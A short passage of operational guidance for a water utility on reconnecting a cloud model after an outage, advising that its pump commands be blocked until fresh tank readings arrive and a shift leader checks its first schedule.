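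Operators should practise reconnecting as well. If the utility's cloud model has been offline for six hours, its tank levels are six hours out of date, and a pump schedule based on them could empty tanks that staff have just filled. The utility should block the model's commands until the model has received fresh readings and a shift leader has checked its first schedule.
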